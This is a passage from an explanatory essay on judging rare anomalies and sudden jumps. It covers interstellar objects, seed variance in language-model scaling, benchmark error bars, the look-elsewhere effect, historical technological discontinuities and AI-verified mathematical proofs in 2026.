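The second figure is much less impressive than it seems, because the three planets were chosen after the object's path was known. The object did not pass close to Earth, and the paper explains this as a way for it to avoid us. Neither a close pass nor a distant one supports the hypothesis much if either can be counted in its favor.

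Two other arguments depended on whether the object was a comet. Hibberd and colleagues said that it showed no sign of escaping gas and was too big to be an asteroid. If all its light came from a solid surface, it would be about 20 km across, and interstellar objects that large should be extremely rare. They accepted that a coma would allow a much smaller solid body, but thought the fuzziness in early images might be blurring caused by the object's motion.

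Further observations removed both arguments. *Non-Gravitational Acceleration in 3I ATLAS* (2025) reports a clear coma, a spectrum that fits evaporating ices, and a small acceleration consistent with escaping gas. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) reports a search that found no credible artificial radio signals. A silent craft would give the same result, so the coma is the more important evidence.

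Hibberd and colleagues had made one prediction that anyone could check. They gave 21 November to 5 December 2025 as the best arrival dates if the object or a probe from it was going to intercept Earth, but nothing arrived.

In 2026 astronomers were studying 3I/ATLAS as a comet. ESO's *Older than the Sun* reports chemical measurements made with the Very Large Telescope in Chile that suggest it formed on the outskirts of an old star system and may be much older than the Sun. In June, International Business Times UK's *Where is the 3I/ATLAS Now?* (2026) still reported a Harvard physicist's claim that it was an alien probe, along with NASA's dismissal of the claim. In September, Todd (2026) interviewed Cyrielle Opitom, who co-led the Very Large Telescope study, about what made the comet special in *We had a visitor from a distant corner of our Galaxy*.

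### What one event shows about how often it happens

Three interstellar objects are now known, but only one, 'Oumuamua, accelerated without a visible coma. In *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, Kipping (2021) worked out what a single event can show about how often such events occur. The method assumes that these events happen at random, at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that astronomers keep searching in the same way.

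Suppose the first event comes after a time *t*₁. If the observers had no idea of the rate beforehand, the probability density for each possible rate is now

P(λ | *t*₁) = *t*₁ × exp(−λ*t*₁)

The average of this distribution is one event per *t*₁, but the spread is very wide. If a survey ran for seven years before it found its first object like 'Oumuamua, the average rate would be one every seven years, and the middle 90 percent of the distribution would run from one every 2.3 years to one every 136 years.

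For any given rate, the chance of no second event within a further time *t*₂ is exp(−λ*t*₂). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives

P(no second event by *t*₂) = 1 / (1 + *t*₂/*t*₁)

In the same example, the chance of finding no second 'Oumuamua in the next nine years is 1/(1 + 9/7), or 44 percent, so we would learn very little from an absence that long. The chance of finding none in 63 years, nine times the original wait, is still 10 percent.

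Kipping tested the formula on black holes tearing stars apart, a known type of event. NASA's TESS telescope detected its first such event after 186 days and its second 530 days later. Under the formula, a wait at least that long had a 26 percent chance, so the gap was not surprising.

The same reasoning applies to Bialy and Loeb's argument that 'Oumuamua appeared too soon to be a natural object. If the true rate were 100 times lower than one every seven years, a seven-year survey would still have about a 1 percent chance of finding one. Luck could just about explain the smallest discrepancy they cited, a factor of 100. It could not explain a factor of 100 million, which would mean that either the theories of natural objects were badly wrong or something had aimed 'Oumuamua at us.

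The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can detect fainter objects than earlier surveys could, so Kipping's formula cannot be applied to it unchanged. Seligman calculated that it should find one to three objects like 'Oumuamua every year, according to the University of Chicago. Bergner and Seligman predict that small interstellar comets will accelerate as 'Oumuamua did, even when their comas are faint or invisible. *The evolution of exocomets and their source populations* (2026) also predicts that the observatory's discoveries will test explanations such as nitrogen ice.

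## One training run per model size: the part played by chance

Researchers usually have only one language model of each size because training is expensive, whereas astronomers have only one 'Oumuamua because no other such object has turned up. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) consider training several large models for comparison too expensive for most developers. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites cost as the reason for running each of its experiments once.

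A graph of score against scale tends to have few points, each from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models among the causes of apparent jumps. The two largest GPT-3 models they tested differed 26-fold in size. Between those two sizes, a score could climb gradually, jump once, or rise and fall several times, and the graph would look the same.

Training only one model at each size also lets luck affect the results. Suppose models of two neighbouring sizes each have an even chance of learning some skill. One time in four, the smaller model will fail and the larger one will succeed, so the graph will show a jump even though size made no difference. Luck can also hide a real change if the larger model is much more likely to learn the skill but the smaller model happens to learn it too.

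### Hundreds of copies of the same small model

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured the effect of chance by repeatedly training small models of the same size, changing only the random seed. At each size, they trained 250 models to count from one given number to another, such as from 5 to 9, and 200 to add. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

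At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, depending on whether the models could handle the longer problems. Zhao and colleagues drew a scaling curve for each seed number. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 stayed low and then jumped, while the curve for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line. These were the most extreme of 250 curves. Each curve is a series of independent draws, because sharing a seed number doesn't link models of different sizes.

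An invented example shows how two clusters produce a jump. Suppose a successful model scores 90 percent and a failed one 5 percent, and the chance of success rises steadily over six sizes:

| Size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 52% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

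The most common score jumps between sizes 3 and 4, although the chance of success rises by only ten percentage points. A developer who trains one model per size has a 40 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump, but only a 12 percent chance of seeing it between sizes 3 and 4. Most of the other possible curves drop at least once as size increases. If two developers each train one model of size 4, about half the time one will report the ability and the other won't.

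The addition models behaved much like this. Their most common score jumped at a certain size. The average score, the share of models scoring above 20 percent, and the average score among those models all rose more gradually, except for a sharp change between two and three layers.

Exact-match scoring can create jumps by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any single token in each answer. They chose this over the average loss, which would hide the few wrong tokens in a failed answer. The two clusters still appeared with this measure, though they were less distinct on the counting task.

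The experiments did show a real threshold, but it came early. Highly successful addition models first appeared at three layers and, in a separate series, at two attention heads per layer, though most models succeeded only at larger sizes. One-layer counting models were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on but never managed longer sequences, however wide the models were.

As the counting models got wider, their average score fell before it rose. The successful models kept improving, but at some widths fewer models succeeded. A dip in a scaling curve may therefore mean that fewer models succeed, even if the successful ones are no worse.

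### Language models with a new top layer

Training hundreds of full-sized language models would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained. To create variation, they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, using 80 different seeds for each mixture.

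When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored close to zero. At 10 percent, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around 25 percent or better. The model with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that level when MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture.

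Guessing among four options earns 25 percent, so a score near zero means that a model is not giving valid answers. The successful copies had mainly relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, and some had also recovered part of their knowledge. This is much less than learning the subjects that MMLU tests, but earlier research had suggested that learning the format makes MMLU scores jump.

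The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on MMLU. A statistical test put the probability of so clear a split below 0.001 if there were really only one cluster. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump across the same 80 seeds. The evidence for the larger model is less certain, because the paper gives the number of seeds for that model as 80 in one place and 20 in another. If all 80 copies succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 4 percent, but with 20 copies it could be as high as 14 percent.

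The experiment shows that chance in a network's top layers can decide whether a real language model learns a skill, even when the layers below are the same. It cannot show how often this happens in full training. A full run starts with random weights in every layer, which leaves more room for chance, but it also has far more data to overcome a bad start. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used too little data for the models to recover fully, a condition in which they expected chance to matter most.

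In another experiment, small models were trained from scratch on made-up English sentences to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, moving the main verb, and a wrong one, moving the first verb. On sentences that distinguished the two rules, most three-layer models scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

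### Full training from different seeds

The Pythia family of models originally had one training run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs, each with a different random seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these runs to see when each model learned some simple skills, such as finishing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text.

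Some of the smaller models never learned to finish the sequence, but all ten models at each of the two sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights, did. The random seed affected when a model learned, though larger models generally learned sooner. In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention pattern from the copy just after a jump and imposed it on the copy just before. This gave the earlier copy most of the ability, which is good evidence that the obstacle had been learning where to attend.

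However, they tested each skill mainly on a single example, and performance on different examples of the same skill jumped at different times. The score on a benchmark that averaged many examples would rise more smoothly. The skills were also basic, and all the models were small by current standards.

Van der Wal and colleagues found training to be largely stable, with similar average accuracy across seeds apart from two unusual runs at 410 million weights. Single skills could still vary by chance, because two models can get the same total by answering different questions correctly. Models that differed only in their seed scored about 0.5 for agreement on individual answers, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

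Evidence is mixed on whether chance matters less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds diverge in their predictions early in training, and that only the larger ones later converge again. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion weights, even when they are trained on the same data in the same order.

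### Why both camps were partly wrong

In these results, some models have a skill that others of the same size lack, and the difference also appears in the loss. This suggests that a better metric will not always smooth out a jump. The results also suggest that one model's success at a given size doesn't establish the size the skill requires, since smaller models may sometimes learn it and another model of the same size may not. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues reported is open to a similar doubt, because they trained only one model at each of their three main sizes.

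Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, describe a model with 13 billion weights that suddenly improved on MMLU after about 800 billion tokens of training, under both accuracy and a continuous metric. The jump was real, but it came from one run, so nobody knows whether a second run with a different seed would have jumped at 600 billion tokens or at a trillion.

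For safety, the more worrying error is to conclude from one failed training run that models of that size cannot do something dangerous. Even ten failures in ten runs would rule out only success rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A forecast for larger models needs both the chance that a run will succeed and the score that a successful run will reach.

### Error bars on a benchmark score

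The simplest error bar treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all those it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score *p* on *n* right-or-wrong questions as

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran each AI system once on their 50 physics problems. With access to the web, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, or 92 percent. The standard error is 3.8 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 84 to 99.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, and the same formula gives an interval from 94 to 102 percent, even though a score can't exceed 100 percent.

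*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula usually makes error bars too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100 percent. The Wilson interval is 81 to 97 percent for Opus and 90 to 99.6 percent for Astra.

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more informative than comparing their intervals. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If two equally good models differed on three problems, all three differences would favour the same model a quarter of the time. It would take six differences, all in one direction, to bring that chance below 5 percent. Astra also solved all 27 problems that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved, plus 22 more, and luck cannot explain that many differences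 in one direction.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models scoring about 50 percent on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, need to be 11 points apart before a comparison of their separate scores is convincing. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. But repeated attempts cannot show how the scores would change with different problems. Miller adds that questions about the same passage of text are not independent, and that allowing for this tripled the error bar on one reading test.

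All these error bars concern one trained model. A claim about a model size or a training method must also allow for the luck of the run. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. The last column below multiplies the standard deviation of their scores by 1.96, which makes it comparable with the margin from the questions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Margin from the questions (points) | Margin from the seed (points) |
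|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | ±8.3 | ±4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±4.0 | ±2.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | ±0.9 | ±0.8 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | ±0.7 | ±1.1 |

Both margins tend to be wider on short tests. Enough questions would shrink the first almost to nothing, but the second need not shrink as far, because models trained from different seeds can differ in ability. For anyone with only one model, that difference acts like a systematic error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of further training on a small language, found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

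Even a correct margin of error can mislead when the runs form two clusters. At size 4 in the invented example, the average score is 52 percent, but no model scores near that. The share of runs that succeed is more useful here than the average.

### When there is only one run

Developers who train a frontier model once can still estimate some of the effect of chance on its scores. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, each with about a billion weights. In both sets, the variation in scores between models had a correlation of about 0.9 with the variation among the last saved copies of a single run. Developers save such copies anyway, so this check needs no extra training.

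Another option is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports three runs of the last tenth of training for a model with 1.6 billion weights, each on different data. The average score over ten benchmarks varied by only 0.1 points.

Both methods can miss the kind of luck that Zhao and colleagues found. If a model failed to learn a skill early in training, its last few copies may all lack it, and so may three versions that branch off near the end. Their close agreement would be weak evidence of what a fresh run would do.

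Developers can look for that kind of luck by training many models with different random seeds at smaller sizes and recording how many succeed. In the invented example, 10, 30 and 45 percent of runs would succeed at the first three sizes, a clear sign that larger models would succeed more often. Developers who trained only one model at each of those sizes would have a 35 percent chance of seeing no successes.

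## How many anomalies prove real, and the effect of looking in many places

Developers can train hundreds of small models and count how often a skill appears by chance, but nobody has counted how often scientific anomalies prove real. OPERA's neutrinos, Boyajian's Star and 'Oumuamua are well known partly because the dramatic reading of each one failed or found little support, so they can help show how misreadings happen but not how common they are. Choosing three cases from a list of Nobel Prizes would bias the estimate the other way, making anomalies seem nearly always real.

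Scientific American's *A Science Breakthrough Too Good to Be True?* argues that the few results that make headlines are more likely to be wrong, and advises readers to assume that an interesting result is probably mistaken. The writer bases this advice on experience rather than a count of results, and the article mentions gravitational waves, which physicists first detected in 2015, as a result that was both exciting and right.

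### Two anomalies that were real

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed a radio source that pulsed every 1.3 seconds. No known star pulsed so regularly, and her team half-jokingly labelled it LGM-1, for "little green men". The obvious ordinary explanation was interference from Earth, but the source kept pace with the stars rather than with the 24-hour day. Bell then found a second source in a different part of the sky, and it seemed very unlikely that two civilisations would be signalling in the same way at the same time. The signals came from neither aliens nor faulty equipment but from pulsars, spinning neutron stars of a kind nobody had observed before.

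In 1998 two teams reported that a standard type of exploding star looked fainter in distant galaxies than it should have. This suggested that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, when most astronomers expected gravity to be slowing it down. One team put its evidence at roughly three to four sigma. An unusual kind of dust that blocked all colours equally could also have dimmed the stars. Astronomers tested this with still more distant explosions, which dust would dim further. If the expansion had instead slowed before it sped up, these explosions would look brighter than the dust explanation predicted. They did look brighter, and measurements of the universe's oldest light also supported the acceleration.

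### Fast radio bursts and the microwave oven

A false signal at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia cast doubt on a real one. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported a radio burst lasting a few milliseconds in recordings from 2001. Its high frequencies arrived before its low ones. Electrons in space delay radio waves this way, by an amount proportional to 1/frequency², and the delay was long enough to suggest that the burst came from far outside the Milky Way.

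Sarah Burke-Spolaor and colleagues then described 16 more signals at Parkes with a similar sweep from high frequencies to low. The telescope's receiver observed 13 patches of sky at once, and these signals appeared in all 13, so they almost certainly came from nearby. The team named them perytons, and some astronomers began to suspect that the 2007 burst was one too.

Emily Petroff and colleagues found the cause of perytons in 2015. A new monitor at the site picked up interference at about 2.4 gigahertz, the frequency of microwave ovens, at the same moments as perytons. The team could make a peryton by opening an oven's door before the oven had finished heating, if the telescope was pointing in a suitable direction.

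The ovens did not explain the fast radio bursts. The bursts appeared in one or a few of the 13 patches, as a source in the sky should, and followed the 1/frequency² rule much more closely than perytons did. Perytons also came mainly during working hours. In 2017 astronomers traced a repeating source of bursts to a distant galaxy, and in 2020 they recorded a similar burst from a magnetar, a strongly magnetic neutron star, in our own galaxy.

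### The look-elsewhere effect

Astronomers and physicists who record a great deal will record some oddities by chance. The *look-elsewhere effect* is the rise in the chance of a striking fluke when researchers search in many places. If each of *N* independent searches has a probability *p* of producing a fluke of a given size, then

P(at least one fluke) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Chance alone produces an excess of three sigma or more in a single search with probability 0.00135. In 500 independent searches, the probability of at least one such excess is 1 − 0.99865⁵⁰⁰, or about 49 percent.

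| Size of excess | Chance in one search | Chance of at least one in 500 searches | Average number in 100,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1 in 740 | 49% | 135 |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | 1.6% | 3 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.014% | 0.03 |

The local p-value is the chance that background noise alone would produce an excess at least as large as the observed one at a fixed place, and the global p-value is the chance that it would do so anywhere in the search. The global value divided by the local one is the *trial factor*. In 2012, ATLAS reported the Higgs boson with a local significance of 5.9 sigma. The search covered masses from 110 to 600 GeV, which gave a trial factor of about 100 and a global significance of 5.1 sigma.

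A search over a continuous range has no obvious *N*. As *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* explains, what matters is roughly how many separate signals would fit side by side in the range. For a common type of search,

trial factor ≈ 1 + *N*√(π/2) × *Z*

where *N* is now the number of effectively independent regions and *Z* is the local significance in sigma. With 5.6 regions and a five-sigma excess, the factor is about 36. It is larger than the number of regions because analysts can also slide the supposed particle's mass within a region to wherever the excess looks biggest.

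It is also unclear where "elsewhere" ends. A student might count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of an experiment might count every analysis the collaboration has run. A three-sigma excess that impresses the student could mean almost nothing to the head. The review therefore recommends that anyone who reports a global p-value state which search it covers.

Looking in many places turns up rare ordinary causes as well as random noise. Kepler watched more than 150,000 stars. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing a collision between planets during the mission, Kepler would have had a 78 percent chance of recording at least one. That would weaken the objection that a collision was an unlikely explanation for Boyajian's Star because Kepler would have needed great luck to catch one.

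### The 750 GeV signal and the five-sigma rule

In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported the excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV. Barlow (2025), in *A History of Disasters*, gives its size as 3.6 sigma in ATLAS and 2.6 sigma in CMS, whereas *Particle Physics Discoveries That Disappeared* (2021) puts it above 4 sigma. The higher figure may combine the two experiments, since (3.6 + 2.6)/√2 is about 4.4.

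These are all local figures, meaning they don't account for the range of masses searched. With that correction, the significance of the excess fell to about 2 sigma at ATLAS and about 1 at CMS. Theorists still wrote hundreds of papers about possible new particles.

Their interest was reasonable, because two experiments had found an excess in the same place. Correcting the combined 4.4 sigma only once, using the trial factor of about 140 that ATLAS's figures imply, leaves roughly 3 sigma. But both experiments were running many other searches. With 300 comparable pairs of searches (an invented number), the chance of at least one coincidence this strong would be about one in five. The much larger 2016 dataset showed no particle at 750 GeV.

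Physicists adopted the five-sigma rule because of many earlier false claims of new particles. In the 1960s they looked for new particles as bumps in graphs, and in 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps every year but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma and experimenters to treat anything smaller as a reason to repeat the experiment.

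Luis Alvarez described a computer program that tested physicists' judgement by hiding a graph of their real data among a hundred graphs simulated with no particle present. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed all the others, including the graph of his own data.

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) adds that the high threshold gave crude protection against faults in detectors. Cousins criticises physicists who apply it automatically, for example when they have already corrected for the number of places searched. The look-elsewhere review recommends keeping the high threshold even after this correction, because a correction for one analysis leaves out all the other analyses in the field. This argument is stronger for a search that could have found a particle anywhere than for a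 measurement whose target physicists fixed in advance.

OPERA's error came from a loose connection in the optical fibre that carried the timing signal. A look-elsewhere correction would not have caught it, because the team measured one quantity that it had chosen beforehand. Even in a million searches, the probability of getting a six-sigma result by chance would have been only about 1 in 1,000.

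Particle physics has other examples of large signals that chance cannot explain. In 1967 an experiment found that the A2 meson seemed to have two masses, with a significance of more than six sigma. Others confirmed this in 1969, but by 1971 the effect had disappeared. Barlow attributes the false signal to very creative selection of data and to a bandwagon, in which experiments that did not see the split did not publish. Statistical corrections for looking in many places cannot account for such unreported searches.

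*Particle Physics Discoveries That Disappeared* concludes that flukes are the most common reason signals vanish. That is plausible for signals of three or four sigma, but the article also lists two of six sigma. Even 100,000 searches would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a six-sigma fluke, so both were probably caused by errors rather than chance.

### Searching many tasks for a jump

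Researchers who look for sudden AI abilities search across tasks, models and metrics. BIG-Bench alone has more than 200 tasks. Testing five families of models on 200 tasks, with three metrics for each, would produce 3,000 curves. If each curve had a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a false jump, three would show one on average. If the curves were also independent, the chance of at least one false jump would be 95 percent.

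In practice the curves are not independent, because the metrics score the same answers and a lucky training run can raise a model's scores on several tasks together. The average number of false jumps is still three, but they come in clusters, so a researcher may see none, or several that appear to confirm one another.

Choosing the steepest curve also exaggerates how steep it is. Suppose a small model's true score is 20 percent on each of 200 tasks, a larger model's is 26 percent, and each task has 100 questions. If chance affects each score independently, the measured improvements will scatter around six points with a standard deviation of about six. The largest will be about 22 points on average. A graph of that task alone would look like a jump, but on a fresh set of questions the improvement would usually be close to six points.

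This cannot explain the biggest jumps, such as GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition, which was far too large to come from a lucky choice of questions. But even when a jump is real, readers may conclude that abilities usually appear suddenly if the steepest of several hundred curves becomes the standard illustration.

Researchers could adapt Alvarez's program to check their own judgement. They would simulate sets of smooth curves with realistic noise, take the steepest curve from each set, and see whether the real curve stands out among them. The noise would have to reflect both the limited number of test questions and the variation between training runs, which nobody knows well for large models.

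Corrections have a cost too, since a stricter threshold misses more real effects. Geneticists, who may test millions of genetic variants for a link to a disease, often limit the expected share of false alarms among their findings instead of trying to avoid every false alarm. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, they rank the *N* p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest rank *k* for which

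*p*(*k*) ≤ (*k*/*N*) × α

where α is the share of false alarms they will accept. They then flag every result up to that rank. With 500 tests and α at 10 percent, a single result needs a p-value below 0.0002 to stand out by itself. If 20 results stand out together, the twentieth needs only 0.004.

This suits a first search for dangerous abilities, where overlooking a real jump may be worse than raising a few false alarms. Testers can then check the flagged tasks with new questions. The second test covers only a few tasks, all chosen in advance, so it needs a much smaller correction.

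### How often technologies have jumped

Past technologies offer some evidence of how often progress is sudden. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which a technology leapt ahead of its previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measures a jump in years:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / (past progress per year) − years since the last value

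If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. Researchers also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the trend, since a jump is less meaningful when the earlier data are noisy or sparse.

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
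| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, and a clear departure | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and a clear departure | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a kilogram of the best explosive was about as powerful as two kilograms of TNT. The first nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 kilograms.

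Such jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, which is a loose upper limit on how common they are. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about 90 suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. This is a sensible way to find jumps and study their causes, but it makes them look more common than they are. The same selection affects the finding that 1.4 percent of new data points produced a large, clear jump.

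The choice of metric mattered here, as it does for language models. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the SS Great Eastern, an enormous ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fitted the earlier data better. The first Atlantic telegraph sent a short message far faster than any ship, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

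Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole distance. When one made the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace points out that anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles.

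*A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids some selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had a big jump, and guessed that about 4 (8 percent) would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. These judgements are rougher, though, because they came mostly from reading each technology's Wikipedia entry.

Missing data can also make steady progress look sudden. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) argued on these grounds that nobody had yet shown a statistically reliable jump in a technology's performance. The warning is fair for sparse records, such as those for early cotton gins, but missing data seems unlikely to explain the jump that came with nuclear weapons.

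Much smaller steps are common. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) examined 29 measures of performance in electronic components, using catalogues with 1.74 million products. The study counted any yearly gain of more than about 26 percent as a substantial advance, and 78 percent of the bursts of such advances lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79 percent of the total gain on average. The 79 percent figure is partly a result of selection, because the sample included only periods with a large gain in the first year.

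The AI Impacts survey included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. That threshold is poorly suited to AI, however, because a model that arrived two years ahead of the trend could leave developers badly unprepared, yet the survey would not count it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the survey in arguing that large jumps are unlikely, partly because progress on many separate problems tends to average out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also found suggestive evidence against sudden large improvements in early 2025, but stressed that there was very little research.

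### Loeb's defence of anomalies

Avi Loeb, who co-wrote the light-sail proposal for 'Oumuamua, argues that scientists are too quick to dismiss anomalies. In *The Power of Anomalies*, published in Scientific American, he accepts that most come from errors or faulty interpretation, citing OPERA's neutrinos. But he points out that some lead to discoveries, and that respected scientists have delayed such discoveries by rejecting the anomalies.

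One of Loeb's examples is the quasicrystal, a solid whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats. Dan Shechtman found one in 1982, although textbooks said such a solid was impossible, and he won a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. Loeb writes that the finding was discredited for decades. That overstates the delay, because crystallographers changed their definition of a crystal to include quasicrystals in the early 1990s. Loeb also cites Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin, who concluded in 1925 that the Sun is mostly hydrogen. Henry Norris Russell, a leading astronomer, persuaded her to play this down but reached the same conclusion himself a few years later.

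High-temperature superconductivity is another anomaly that proved real. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that limit, and the next year another did so above 90 kelvin. Anyone who had dismissed the first result as an error would have missed the start of much faster progress.

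These cases support investigating anomalies, but they do little to support any particular explanation of one. An anomaly counts against the accepted account, and in favour of every rival that made it more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that two rivals predict an anomaly equally well:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the anomaly if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
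| The accepted account | 98% | 0.1% | 33% |
| An unknown natural cause | 1.99% | 10% | 67% |
| Alien technology | 0.01% | 10% | 0.3% |

The accepted account is now in serious doubt, but an unknown natural cause is still 199 times as likely as aliens. Only a test that can distinguish between those two explanations could change that ratio. Shechtman and Payne-Gaposchkin were in a stronger position than Loeb was with 'Oumuamua, because other scientists could grow more quasicrystals and measure the Sun's light again.

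A sudden rise in a language model's score is likewise evidence against smooth progress, but it does not show that the model has learned to plan or reason. The score could also rise because the test problems appeared in the model's training data. Success on newly written problems would help to distinguish between these explanations.

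## Whether AI abilities have jumped since 2025

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stricter test than newly written ones, because nobody has an answer that could have leaked to the model. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that AI had found many publishable results but no "world-beating breakthrough". By November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

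That looks like a jump, but people use the word loosely. A model can gain an ability on trend and still surprise nearly everyone. It helps to ask separately whether the ability is real, whether it came faster than earlier progress suggested, and whether anyone forecast it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The main results of 2026 came from two companies:

| Date | Problem solved | Who released the solution |
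|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which turned out to be false | OpenAI |
| About 1 August | Ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade | OpenAI |
| September | The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids | OpenAI |
| 6 October | The Unique Games Conjecture, in a release of 722 papers | OpenAI |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, working with Claude |
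| 23 November | Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP | Anthropic, then OpenAI |

Quanta Magazine (2026) called the May result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, probably no efficient program can approximate the best answer even slightly better than a standard method does. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a well-known estimate.

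Several of these proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

Such a proof avoids most of the faults that distort benchmark scores. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the training data could not contain a proof. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it can't guess 17 million lines of valid reasoning. The checker applies fixed rules to each step, so it doesn't depend on an answer key that may be wrong. A single valid proof also shows that the system can do the task at least once, whereas a benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of questions.

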